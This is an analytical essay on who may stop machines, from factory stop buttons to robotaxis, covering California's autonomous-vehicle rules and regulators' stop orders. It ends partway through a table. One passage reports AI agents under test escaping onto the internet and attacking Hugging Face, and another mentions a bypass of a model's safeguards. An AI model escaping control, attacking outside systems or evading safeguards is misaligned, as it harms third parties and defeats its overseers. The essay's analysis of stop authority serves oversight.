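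Sah and Stiglitz then dropped the assumption that people judge the same way in both arrangements. A firm in a polyarchy knows that nobody will recheck its decision and that the other firm has already turned down some of the projects it receives, so it sets a higher bar for accepting them. This can reverse the result of their first model, in which a worse mix of projects favours the hierarchy. In an example where good and bad projects are equally large, once people adjust their standards, the polyarchy does better whenever fewer than half the projects are good.

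For stop buttons, this means p and q depend on the voting rule. A worker whose single press will halt the whole plant is likely to hesitate longer than one whose press only counts as a vote, and will press wrongly less often. Toyota uses this effect by having the team leader look at the problem before the line halts, so that workers can pull the cord freely. A designer who requires two presses instead of one should expect more correct presses and more wrongful ones, so the second press will protect against wrongful stops less than the model predicts.

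Sah and Stiglitz also point out that a rule of acceptance in one arrangement matches a rule of veto in the other. "Anyone may stop the machine" has the same logic as "the machine runs only while everyone consents", but the two differ in practice when somebody does nothing. If a holder faints, a machine with a stop button keeps running, while one with a handle that must be held down stops. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, later extended the analysis to committees and worked out their best size and how many members should have to agree.

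### The unilateralist's curse

In the cost model, wrongful presses may come from pranksters. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that well-meaning people produce them too. In the paper's model, each of N people estimates the value of an action, with a random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the action is in fact harmful and each person has probability p of misjudging it, at least one will act with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, the same formula as for wrongful stops. When the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the chance that at least one of four people acts is about one half. None of them needs to be biased or selfish, because one person's error is enough for the action to go ahead.

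The same thing happens when any one person can block an action, as each permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can. Stopping a machine is a kind of blocking. If forty conscientious engineers can each press a stop button, one of them will sooner or later halt a machine that the other 39 think is safe. *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse*, a LessWrong post, makes this point about reviewers who can each censor an article. A commenter adds that some vetoes don't fully block an action, since others can go ahead by another route. Quick restarts weaken a stop in a similar way, which makes a wrongful stop less harmful and allows more people to hold the button. But Bostrom and colleagues note that people who can undo one another's actions may get into a damaging tug-of-war, which is a reason to give restart authority to someone other than whoever pressed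 the button.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should become less willing to act alone. They can share what they know, require more certainty before acting, or defer to a rule. One such rule lets an arbitrary member of the group, such as the tallest, decide. In their simulation of five people, this rule did nearly as well as more elaborate methods. A majority vote came close to the best possible result.

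But a majority vote is not the best rule for every stop button. With five holders and wrongful stops costing $100,000 each, requiring three presses would cost about $318 a week, compared with $185 for requiring two. Each holder fails to press in 40% of emergencies but presses wrongly only once in a hundred weeks, so requiring a majority mostly guards against the rarer mistake. The tallest-decides rule has a more obvious defect, since the tallest person may be absent.

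Critics of the curse argue that people already hold back too much. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* lists conformity, loyalty and fear of punishment among the pressures against acting alone. One of its examples of useful defiance is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a 1983 missile warning to be false. Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this, writing that if other forces already discourage people from acting alone, the curse may bring the amount of such action closer to the right level.

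Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but doubts that the curse often matters, because institutions have learned to catch individual errors. A researcher who finds a promising drug molecule with possible side effects should usually pass it on, since many later stages check for dangers. Armstrong thinks the curse is most serious for rare disasters, weakly regulated fields and new technologies. By that standard, a plant with decades of shutdown records can trust its rules more than the first city to license walking robots can.

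Research on bystanders is the best available evidence on whether the design of a stop button should guard against people who are too eager to press it or too reluctant.

### Holders who wait for one another

The model assumes that p stays at 0.6 however many people hold the button, but psychologists have long found that an individual is less likely to help when others are present. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) pooled 105 results covering more than 7,700 participants and found an average effect of 0.35 of a standard deviation, which is moderate. The effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies, perhaps because people recognise those faster.

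Game theorists explain the effect with the volunteer's dilemma. Everyone wants somebody to help, but helping is a burden, so each person would rather someone else did it. *Modeling Helping Behavior in Emergency Evacuations Using Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (2020) applies this to people who pass an injured person on their way out of a room. Suppose the burden of helping is a tenth of what the rescue is worth to each person. In the symmetric equilibrium, where each is indifferent between helping and waiting, two people each help with probability 0.9, and nobody helps 1% of the time. With five people, each helps with probability 0.44, and nobody helps 5.6% of the time. With twenty, nobody helps 8.9% of the time.

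If people behaved like this, adding holders would increase missed stops as well as wrongful ones, and the best number would be very small. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) reports that experiments confirm only half of the theory. Each person becomes less likely to help as the group grows, but researchers typically don't find a drop in the chance that at least one person helps.

Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2019), in *Would I Be Helped?*, found similar evidence in security footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander stepped in to calm things down or help in 90.9% of them. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and nearly four intervened. Help was more likely in larger crowds, with each additional bystander multiplying the odds that somebody would help by 1.10.

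The crowds were much less safe than independent helpers would have been, though. If each of 16 people had intervened independently at the observed average rate of about 23%, one or two cases out of a hundred would have gone without help. The actual number was nine. Some of the gap arises because crowd sizes varied and small crowds fail more often. Even so, the cost model predicts a 9% failure rate for two or three holders with p = 0.6, so a rough estimate of missed stops can treat a crowd of sixteen strangers as two or three such holders.

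Street fights are also an imperfect guide to machines. A fight is loud and obviously dangerous, while a robot pressing quietly against someone may look like a machine at work. Bystanders in a fight can also physically support one another, which Fischer and colleagues found reduces the bystander effect, but a person can push a stop button without help. The riders who walked past the trapped man at Davis station suggest that designers should expect more hesitation than Philpot and colleagues saw if a machine's emergencies are hard to recognise.

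Research on guards offers a way to add hesitation to the model. Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that extra guards at nuclear sites might reduce security, partly because each would rely on the others. In one of his examples, each added guard lowers every other guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is worthless. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that multiplying effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95 for each added guard is more plausible, and that the force then never collapses. Bunn also stressed that nobody had data to show which figure was right. A simulation by Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, supported two of Sagan's three reasons why extra guards might backfire, but a simulation can't supply the missing data.

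In the $1,000 case, using Bunn's 0.85 lowers the best number of holders from five to four and raises the weekly cost from $59 to about $198. With 0.95, the best number rises to six, at about $82. Hesitation therefore changes the best number only slightly but can more than triple the cost, which suggests designers should worry less about the exact number of holders than about getting them to press.

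One cause of hesitation is fear of looking foolish. *Bystander effect emerges from individual psychological prospects* (2026) models a person who thinks each witness has a 12% chance of disapproving. The perceived risk that at least one will disapprove is 12% with one witness, 47% with five and 87% with sixteen. In this model, fewer people act as the crowd grows, even if every witness would approve. A sign saying that anyone may press the button lowers the perceived risk, whereas a prominent threat of fines probably raises it.

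An employer can also name one person on each shift who has a duty to press the stop, while leaving everyone else free to press it. Suppose the named person presses it in 95% of emergencies, and the other four, now relying on that person, each press it in 40% instead of 60%. The chance that nobody presses it is then 0.65%, compared with 1.0% for five people with equal responsibility.

### One attacker among the holders

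Each new holder may also be hostile, or lose a key to someone who is. If each has a 1% chance of being an attacker, the chance of at least one attacker is about 5% with five holders and 39% with fifty. If one press is enough, that attacker can stop the machine at will. If the machine requires two presses, it takes two attackers to stop it reliably, and the chance of at least two is 0.1% with five holders and 9% with fifty.

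A lone attacker can still weaken a two-press rule by pressing repeatedly, so that a single mistaken press by a colleague stops the machine. With four other holders, that happens in 3.9% of weeks, about forty times the normal rate of wrongful stops. The machine should therefore record who pressed, and a supervisor should follow up every press that no other holder matched.

An attacker who holds the stop can also do harm by refusing to press it. If two people must both press, either can prevent a stop. If any two of five holders can stop the machine, one who refuses raises the chance of a missed stop from 8.7% to 17.9%, but the other four can still halt it. The two-man rule that Bunn describes for handling nuclear weapons suits actions that must not happen by mistake, so copying it unchanged for an emergency stop would be dangerous. Bunn's point about numbers does apply to emergency stops.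 A larger force can keep two people at every critical post, but if it hires in a hurry, it may relax its background checks and let the attacker in.

### The time a second press takes

Waiting for a second person to press the stop adds delay. Suppose three holders each take an average of 20 seconds to respond to an emergency, with independent and exponentially distributed delays. On average, the first press comes after about 7 seconds and the second after about 17. Ten more seconds may not matter in a refinery, but a delivery robot moving at 1.5 metres per second would travel another 15 metres in that time.

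The loss is worse if the harm is complete within ten seconds. Each of five holders then has a 24% chance of pressing in time. A single-press stop misses 26% of emergencies, and a two-press stop misses 66%. In the $100,000 case, the cost of requiring two presses out of five rises from $185 a week to about $760, which is not much better than having no stop. The holders may also be slower together than alone. *Booze, Bars, and Bystander Behavior* cites earlier research finding that people take longer to decide to help when others are around.

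The designer must also decide how long the first press stays active. The earlier calculation treated any two wrongful presses in the same week as a stop. If a press expires after an hour, the formula for spurious trips gives about 0.00001 wrongful stops a week from independent mistakes, and their weekly cost falls from $98 to just over $1. An hour is also long enough for almost any genuine second press to arrive. Shortening that time to a few seconds would save at most another dollar a week, and the machine might not stop when two people both see the danger but react at different speeds.

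Remembering each press for only a short time does not prevent wrongful stops when several holders make the same mistake. If a tenth of wrongful presses come from something that alarms several holders at once, such as harmless steam that looks like smoke, those presses add about $100 a week whatever the time limit. Genuine presses may be less well coordinated than these false ones. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* notes that there is surprisingly little research on whether and how bystanders coordinate in real emergencies, so there is very little evidence that a rule requiring two strangers to press together would work. Where the machine can safely slow down, a designer can make it less dependent on that coordination by letting the first press slow it to a crawl and the second stop it.

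## Robots on public streets

Unlike a factory, which can control who comes near its robots, a city can't control who steps in front of a driverless taxi. In practice, anyone on the street can therefore stop one, although no law gives them stop authority. The car can't distinguish a lost child from a robber, and it must not run over either, so it stops for both. The person in the road also controls the restart, since the car has to wait until they move.

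### Traffic cones and people in the road

In 2023, activists immobilised driverless cars by placing traffic cones on the bonnets, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing. A human driver could get out and remove the cone, but a driverless car has nobody to do that. Programming the car to drive off with an unidentified object on its bonnet would be dangerous, because the object could be a person's arm.

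Better computer security can't prevent this kind of wrongful stop, because the activists exploited the caution that protects pedestrians. Engineers could program the car to recognise cones, but a prankster could then use a blanket. Shortening the stop is more useful, for instance by having a remote worker look through the car's cameras and ask a passer-by to lift the cone off.

People who block an occupied robotaxi may be able to trap its passengers. A reader commenting on Techdirt's *Should Police Have The Right To Take Control Of Self-Driving Cars?* imagined a gang spreading out across the road to make the car stop, then closing in behind it so that it can't reverse. The same people might hesitate in front of a human driver, who could panic and accelerate, but they can count on a robotaxi to stay where it is.

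### What a passenger can override

California's rules give passengers almost no control over an autonomous car. *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, issued by the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, defines a passenger as someone with no role in operating the vehicle. Passengers may summon the car and enter a destination. If something goes wrong, the car must let them talk to the company's remote staff, but someone other than the passenger decides what to do.

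Safe Autonomy's *I have to get out NOW from my autonomous vehicle* (2022), a blog post by the safety engineer Philip Koopman, considers when passengers should have more power over the car. They may need to escape a cabin fire or another passenger. If somebody threatens them at a traffic light, they may want the stopped car to drive off. If they suspect that the police officer pulling the car over is a criminal in disguise, they may want it to keep going, at least until an emergency dispatcher confirms that the stop is genuine. In a wildfire, they might reasonably order the car through smoke that it would normally avoid.

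Human drivers can do all of this if they accept responsibility for the consequences. But Koopman points out that the only person in a robotaxi may be drunk or eight years old. An eight-year-old should not be able to get out in the middle of a highway to avoid school. A fourteen-year-old, however, may be mature enough to demand an emergency stop when the car heads into flood water, or to get a younger sibling out of a cabin full of smoke.

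Koopman concludes that no policy will be perfect, but the power to stop the car can at least be separated from the power to make it drive on. Nearly any passenger could safely be allowed to stop the car and, once it has stopped away from fast traffic, open the door. Some would misuse this to block a street or get out on a bridge with no footpath, but a passenger trapped in a burning car may die. A remote worker who can see the street should decide whether the car drives on, because the people in front of it may be innocent. The worker should only be able to steer around people or reverse away from them.

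This division depends on the remote worker answering quickly. Koopman doubts that companies can guarantee this, because a natural disaster would make many passengers call at once while the emergency services were also busy. Slow responses did become a problem with San Francisco's robotaxis three years later, although emergency dispatchers, rather than passengers, were left waiting on the phone.

### When only the company can move the car

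A stopped robotaxi is usually safe for its passengers, but it may endanger someone across town if it is blocking an ambulance. San Francisco officials were complaining about this by January 2023, when the county's transport authority asked the state not to let Waymo, now the largest robotaxi company, operate commercially throughout the city. Its letter described emergency calls about driverless cars that had stopped in traffic for a few minutes to several hours. The reported stops were probably a fraction of the total, because most happened late at night when few people were around to notice.

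A firefighter can wave the driver of an ordinary car out of the way. The City and County of San Francisco's slide deck *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) argues that eye contact, simple gestures and on-the-spot conversation are much faster than the substitutes offered by driverless car companies, such as customer service lines and remote advisers. The city couldn't measure the delay properly because Cruise, then Waymo's main rival there, did not disclose how long its cars' unexpected stops lasted.

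The problem has spread beyond San Francisco. In Austin, Texas, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a shooting. *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* (Moon, 2026) reports that a police officer drove the car away. Because the car had a steering wheel the officer could use, the delay ended without anyone at Waymo having to move the car.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. At a hearing in March 2026, city officials showed footage of fire engines and buses stuck behind stalled Waymo cars, according to *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage*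 (Wang, 2026).

Waymo gives its own account in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a junction where everyone stops and takes turns, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small. On the night of the power cut, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but so many asked for confirmation at once that requests backed up, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended the service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

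The California State Assembly paper counts 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The cars crossed more than four dark traffic signals for every long stop, a poor record for a city in an emergency, though it would be respectable in an experiment. Dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive to demand that the company clear the streets.

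Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that two months later, about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That may be plenty when cars ask for help at different times. But if 500 cars ask at once and each request takes a minute, the last car waits about seven minutes, even if all 70 agents drop everything else. A power cut can cause this kind of common-cause failure, in which many cars need help together, just as bad calibration can make sensors in a process plant fail together. The average number of requests on a normal day is therefore a poor guide to the staff needed.

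Most of those agents could not have moved a stranded car anyway, because they advise the driving software but do not steer. About half work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Only a special team in the United States could move a stopped vehicle, as The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports. That team also deals with collisions, the police and towing.

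More staff would not have solved everything. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others, so they had to be freed in the right order, which is hard if each remote agent deals with one car at a time. A poor system for sorting requests could also make delays grow faster than a staff shortage alone would. Smith also wondered whether the cars might have rejected everything the agents suggested. Waymo instead blames the backlog of requests, and its remedy is to give the cars information about power cuts so that they ask for help less often. That would relieve the agents, but the software would make more of the decisions that Waymo once thought needed a human check.

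### What California now requires

In 2024, before the power cut, California's legislature passed AB 1777, most of which took effect on 1 July 2026. The DMV adopted regulations to implement it in April 2026. The text of the law on FindLaw and California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* together create the following powers.

| Rule | Who gets the power | What they can do | What stands in an impostor's way |
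|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency phone line, answered within 30 seconds | Police, firefighters, medics and dispatchers | Ask a remote worker to immobilise the car, move it or let them move it | The worker's judgement |
| Voice link in the car, also answered within 30 seconds | The same officials, when near the car | Make the same requests | The worker's judgement, helped by any view of the caller |
| Manual override, if the car has one | Police and firefighters | Immobilise or move the car themselves | Whatever lock the maker fits |
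| Emergency geofencing message | Police, firefighters, medics and dispatchers | Close an area to the fleet for a period they set | Arrangements that the agency and the company make beforehand |
| Quarterly immobilisation reports | The DMV | See where and for how long cars were stranded | The company files the reports itself |
| Restrictions on the permit | The DMV | Cut the size of the fleet, its area or its hours, or require a person in each car | A formal order, which the company can challenge at a hearing |

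The first two rules would have helped the dispatcher who waited 53 minutes, but only if the person who answered could do something useful. The law requires the remote worker to be able to immobilise the car, let an official move it, "or" make it move as the official directs. Read literally, this wording would let a company provide only the first option, which doesn't help when the car is already blocking an ambulance. The DMV should clarify that companies must provide at least one way to get the car out of the road.

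The law doesn't require companies to fit an override, so a car without a steering wheel may have nothing for a firefighter to use. The override clause also names only law enforcement and firefighters, although an ambulance crew may be the first to find the road blocked. Paramedics can still call the remote worker, but they can't do what the officer did in Austin unless the company gives them access to the override too.

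An emergency geofencing message identifies an area, for instance by address or coordinates. Driverless cars already inside must leave and no others may enter, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The company must send the order to its fleet within two minutes of receiving the message, but that limit doesn't cover how long the cars take to leave. A car waiting for permission to cross a dark junction might receive the order promptly and still be there half an hour later. An agency that wants to use these messages should sign up in advance, because the company has 30 business days to supply the information the agency needs.

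The DMV used to learn of stranded cars only from social media and the news. Companies must now file immobilisation reports that state how long the car was stopped, what they tried before a person moved it, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stood on railway tracks. But a stop counts as an immobilisation only if somebody has to retrieve the car or drive it, on the spot or remotely. A car that blocks a lane for ten minutes while it waits for advice, then drives on by itself, doesn't count. Many of the stops on 20 December may have been like this, so the reports could miss much of what happens on a similar night. Adding a time threshold, such as the two minutes used in San Francisco's count, would bring these stops into the reports.

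The DMV can limit a company's whole fleet by restricting its permit, without having to shut the fleet down. When Cruise's cars obstructed emergency crews in August 2023, the only formal choices were to suspend or revoke the permit, so officials negotiated a voluntary halving of the fleet. They later took away Cruise's permit over another incident. The DMV can now order such a cut itself, and can do so immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. It also controls when the restriction ends, because the company must first show how it has corrected the problem.

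Police can also report a car's traffic violation to the company, which must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it urgent. The notice carries no set penalty, and according to the legislature's paper, it is unclear how an officer would check that the company had passed it on.

### A false fire captain

AB 1777 sets no procedure for checking the identity of someone who rings the emergency line. A caller could claim to be a fire captain and ask the worker who answers to move a car into an alley where accomplices are waiting for its passenger. The law requires the worker to have "situational awareness" of the cars, so a careful worker can look for a fire engine, and can also ring the fire department back. But the worker has been told to answer within 30 seconds and may be reluctant to delay a real rescue.

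The regulations also make companies certify that their cars meet current industry standards for resisting cyberattacks and false control commands. Certification doesn't stop someone from tricking an authorised worker into giving a genuine command. The car may not reliably reject a dangerous command either. Companies told a Senate inquiry that their software would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff, but Senator Markey's office (2026) reports that a federal investigation of a Waymo incident casts doubt on this.

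A company could reduce the risk by asking for more proof when a false request would do more harm. A worker could keep a stationary car in place at the request of almost any caller, because a false request would only cause a delay. Before sending an occupied car somewhere else, the worker should see the official through the cameras or confirm the request with a dispatcher. Geofencing messages need the strictest check that the sender is entitled to give the order, because one false message could clear a whole neighbourhood of robotaxis. The law lets officials send these messages by "commonly available communication methods", which is convenient in a fire but leaves the company to work out how to recognise a forgery.

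### Police control and its critics

Techdirt's article responds to a report by the research organisation RAND on how police might deal with driverless cars. In one of RAND's examples, an officer directing traffic gestures to a car whose occupant is looking at a phone, and the car stops. In another, an officer orders an empty car to leave the scene of an emergency. In a third, an officer who has a judge's approval asks a car who its occupants are and where it has been.

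According to the article, a special channel for the police would attract hackers and make surveillance easier. Its readers fear that police might halt every car in a district to catch one suspect, or stop drivers merely because they turned round before a checkpoint. One reader recalls that after cities gave emergency vehicles a device to change traffic lights, illicit copies appeared. Another asks who would be responsible if an officer stopped a car carrying a badly injured child to hospital.

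Several readers reply that the police don't need a new way to stop autonomous cars, because a car that obeys traffic law already pulls over for sirens and flashing lights. This is a strong argument against a remote kill switch. An officer with a siren has to be near the car and in plain view, which makes it harder to stop cars secretly or in large numbers, and a police car is harder for a hacker to fake than a radio command. The safeguard is incomplete, though, because a criminal can buy police equipment and the car's software might not recognise the disguise.

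But the siren argument doesn't address San Francisco's problem of cars that had already stopped and would not move. To get such a car out of the way, a fire crew needs some power to drive or direct it. California mostly answers the critics by putting a company worker between the officer and the car, so that police have no general remote control. AB 1777 also limits geofencing and use of the override to emergencies, which it defines as sudden events that demand immediate action, and gives officers no access to passengers' names or travel histories.

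These limits are better than a secret police channel, but they depend on somebody checking afterwards. AB 1777 doesn't require an official who closes an area or moves a car to record the reason. A city could add that requirement cheaply, and the record would also show who was responsible if the decision delayed the injured child.

### The first months under the new rules

Three days after the emergency line became compulsory, some Waymo cars ran out of power in heavy Fourth of July traffic in San Francisco and had to wait for tow trucks, according to Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (2026). Answering the emergency line quickly does not help when a car has no power to move. On 8 July the federal road safety regulator wrote to companies that it had found a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews. Most of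 those incidents presumably happened before the new rules, so the letter is weak evidence of whether the rules work. The first immobilisation reports to cover a full quarter are for July to September 2026, and without published figures it is too early to know whether blockages have become shorter.

On 30 September the governor signed a second law, SB 1246, which takes effect in July 2028. According to The Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026), companies will have to send local technicians who can drive or tow a stranded car. They will also need enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions that may run at once, which directly addresses the backlog of December 2025. The DMV will publish quarterly statistics for each company.

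A company can face a penalty of up to $10,000 per vehicle if its car blocks emergency crews for more than 30 minutes. *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), from San Francisco's transport authority (SFCTA), adds that the half-hour starts when officials ask for a technician. The penalty gives companies a reason to keep technicians nearby, but half an hour is a long time for someone in cardiac arrest, so crews will still need a way to move the car themselves.

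An early draft of SB 1246 would have required an emergency steering wheel in every driverless commercial vehicle, according to a California State Senate analysis. An amended version, described by the California State Assembly, let companies choose between a manual override and remote staff who can put the car in neutral. A few firefighters can push a car in neutral without knowing how to operate it, so the power to put it in neutral is a good one to share widely on level ground. It is less suitable on San Francisco's hills, and the remote option fails if the radio link is down or nobody answers.

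### Delivery robots

California's rules also apply to self-driving delivery vehicles on the road, and since April 2026 they have covered lorries of more than 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes). Companies that run these heavier lorries must provide the emergency phone line and act on geofencing messages, but AB 1777 exempts the lorries from its rules on voice links and overrides. The rules are a poor guide to the small robots that carry meals along the pavement, because even the slowest class in the DMV's definitions can exceed 20 miles per hour, several times walking pace.

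A sidewalk delivery robot can let more people stop it than a driverless taxi can. It carries no passenger for an attacker to trap, and because it moves at walking pace, stopping rarely endangers anyone behind it. Its maker can put a stop button on the outside for anyone to use, along with a release that lets people roll the robot aside but not drive it under its own power. If the robot stops across a wheelchair ramp, a wheelchair user shouldn't have to call the company before it can be moved. A thief could also use the release, so the robot should keep its cargo locked and report its position.

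## When only the maker or owner can stop the machine

Only Waymo could move most of its stranded cars in San Francisco. This kept impostors from moving them, but it also left fire engines stuck behind them. A company that keeps sole control of the stop channel makes the same tradeoff. A designer can keep most of the arrangement's advantages by leaving the channel with the maker and giving somebody else the authority to order a stop.

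### The case for a single holder

The maker usually knows best what its machine will do when it stops. A stranger who cuts the power to a walking robot may make it fall on somebody, whereas the maker can have it put down its load and kneel. A maker with a radio link can also correct every machine at once. Perez recounts that in December 2023 the US road safety regulator recalled about two million Teslas because of their Autosteer feature. Tesla carried out the recall by sending the cars new software with more warnings and restrictions, without taking any off the road.

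Responsibility is also easier to assign when only the maker or owner can stop the machine, because a court knows whose decision to examine. If fifty people could have stopped it, each could blame the others.

When fewer parties hold stop authority, attackers also have fewer logins to steal and fewer people to impersonate. Perez warns that each additional body with this authority gives an impostor another identity to use, so the machine's operator has to check both who sent a command and whether that sender may order that particular stop.

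Sometimes only someone far from a machine can stop its misuse. In spring 2022 Russian troops took 27 pieces of John Deere farm machinery, worth nearly $5 million, from a dealer in occupied Melitopol, Ukraine. A local businessman told CNN that some of it travelled more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where the thieves found that somebody had locked the machines remotely. A stop button on a harvester would not have helped, because the thieves were the ones near enough to press it. But the businessman said the thieves seemed to be looking for experts to bypass the remote lock, and they could still sell the machines for parts.

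### Holders who do not know, or do not act

A maker may be unable to help because it doesn't know its own system is causing the trouble. In July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out onto the internet, and 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing its source, so if it had needed the maker's permission to defend itself, it would not have known whom to ask. Perez reports that OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents four days later.

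A maker may also know about the danger and have reasons to carry on. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise kept its driverless cars in service for another three weeks, until California's DMV intervened.

The DMV said Cruise at first showed DMV officials the video only up to the first stop. Lawyers whom Cruise hired to review what happened found that employees had tried to play the whole video over a poor internet connection and had not pointed out the dragging. In both accounts, the company that could stop the cars also held the evidence for stopping them. A regulator that relies on the maker to report danger therefore needs its own access to the machine's recordings.

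Perez examined the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found commitments to delay development or withhold a release, but nothing about halting a model that is already running. The companies also decide for themselves whether a model is dangerous enough for those commitments to apply.

Owners who are willing to stop a machine may have no way to do it, or may not know whether the way they have works. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks. The survey found that 79% of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time.

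### Stopping machines that other people depend on

A maker may still be able to stop a machine after selling it. In 2025 Ruter, the public transport authority for the Oslo region, tested two electric buses underground, where outside signals couldn't reach them. One was a new bus from the Chinese maker Yutong and the other an older one from the Dutch maker VDL. The VDL bus could not receive software updates wirelessly. Yutong could update its bus through a mobile connection that also gave it access to the controls for the battery and power supply, so Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable.

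Ruter did not report that Yutong had ever stopped a bus remotely. It also found that it could disconnect the bus from the internet by removing its SIM card, although the bus would then lose remote updates. The test is good evidence that the stop channel existed, but it does not show how likely anyone was to use it. A maker with the same access to every bus could halt them all in one morning, which could do much more harm than a driver's emergency brake. Before signing the contract, while the maker still has a reason to agree to limits, a buyer should therefore ask who else can stop the machine.

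A company can also stop machines it neither made nor owns by withholding a service they need. In September 2022 Ukraine asked SpaceX to enable its Starlink satellite internet near occupied Crimea so that naval drones could attack Russian ships. Elon Musk refused, and later wrote that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war". In 2025 Reuters reported that Musk had also ordered coverage cut over parts of southern Ukraine during a counteroffensive in autumn 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

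Civilian machines have the same dependence as weapons, though commanders' control over weapons raises further questions. If a robot stops whenever it loses its network connection, the network company can stop it, even if nobody meant to give the company that authority.

### One login and a hundred cars

In early 2010, more than 100 drivers in Austin, Texas, found that their cars would not start or their horns would not stop honking. Their dealer, Texas Auto Center, had fitted the cars with a device that let its staff disable the ignition or sound the horn when a buyer fell behind on payments. Police accused a laid-off employee of using a colleague's login to get in after the dealer had closed his own account. He allegedly began with particular customers, then found a list of about 1,100 and worked through it alphabetically.

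Some owners missed work, and others paid for tow trucks. The device could not stop a running car, which kept a malicious command from causing a crash. The trouble lasted about five days, until the dealer reset all its employees' passwords.

Only the dealer had shutdown access, as the case for a single holder recommends, but every employee with a login could stop any car. A limit of five cars a day per login would have kept the damage to about 25 cars over those five days, and staff chasing a few late payments might never have noticed the limit.

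An emergency stop for a robot fleet must be able to halt every robot at once, because a faulty software update may make them all dangerous at the same time. The operator could let any trained employee halt one robot, and give the power to halt the whole fleet to a few duty managers with separate logins.

### Who can compel the holder

When a maker won't stop its machines, a regulator or a court may be able to force it to. Perez explains that agencies can usually order a stop at once and defend the order in court later, while courts mostly act after the harm and need somebody to bring a case. Neither is fast enough to save someone a machine is already hurting, but they can stop the rest of the fleet before it hurts somebody else, as two orders show.

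On 24 October 2023, 22 days after the pedestrian's injury, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to test and run driverless cars, effective immediately. Cruise could still test cars in California with a safety driver, and the DMV told the company what it had to do to apply to get its permits back. Two days later, Cruise voluntarily halted its driverless cars in the rest of the country.

The second order came on 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released an AI model called Fable 5 to the public. The US Commerce Department used export controls, which are meant to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreigners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes an order to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the US, from Fable 5 and a related but more restricted model, Mythos 5. The order even covered Anthropic's foreign employees.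 The company could not sort its users by nationality, according to Perez, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

Anthropic believed the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, but said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. The technique had uncovered a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to all companies would essentially halt new releases across the industry. The government published neither the directive nor its legal basis, so it is hard for outsiders to judge who was right. Access returned in stages, and Fable was available worldwide again on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a filter to block the technique.

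The DMV could leave part of Cruise's business running because California already issued separate permits for cars with and without a safety driver. The Commerce Department's order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no control that could cut off just that group, so American customers lost access to the models too. For a robot fleet, the likely orders are to remove the robots from one district, switch off one function or withdraw one version of the software. A maker that builds a separate control for each can obey one of these orders without stopping everything else.

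A regulator also has to know whether the maker has obeyed. An inspector can see whether a robotaxi is parked, but software is harder to check because a company can copy it quickly. Perez notes that when the Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo company Everalbum to delete a face-recognition model in 2021, the proof of deletion was the company's own sworn statement.

### What the new laws say about ordering a stop

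Lawmakers in the United States and Europe have begun to write rules for stopping AI systems. Most of these rules concern whether a system must have a way to be stopped, with much less detail about who may order a stop.

| Text | Who may order a stop | When | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
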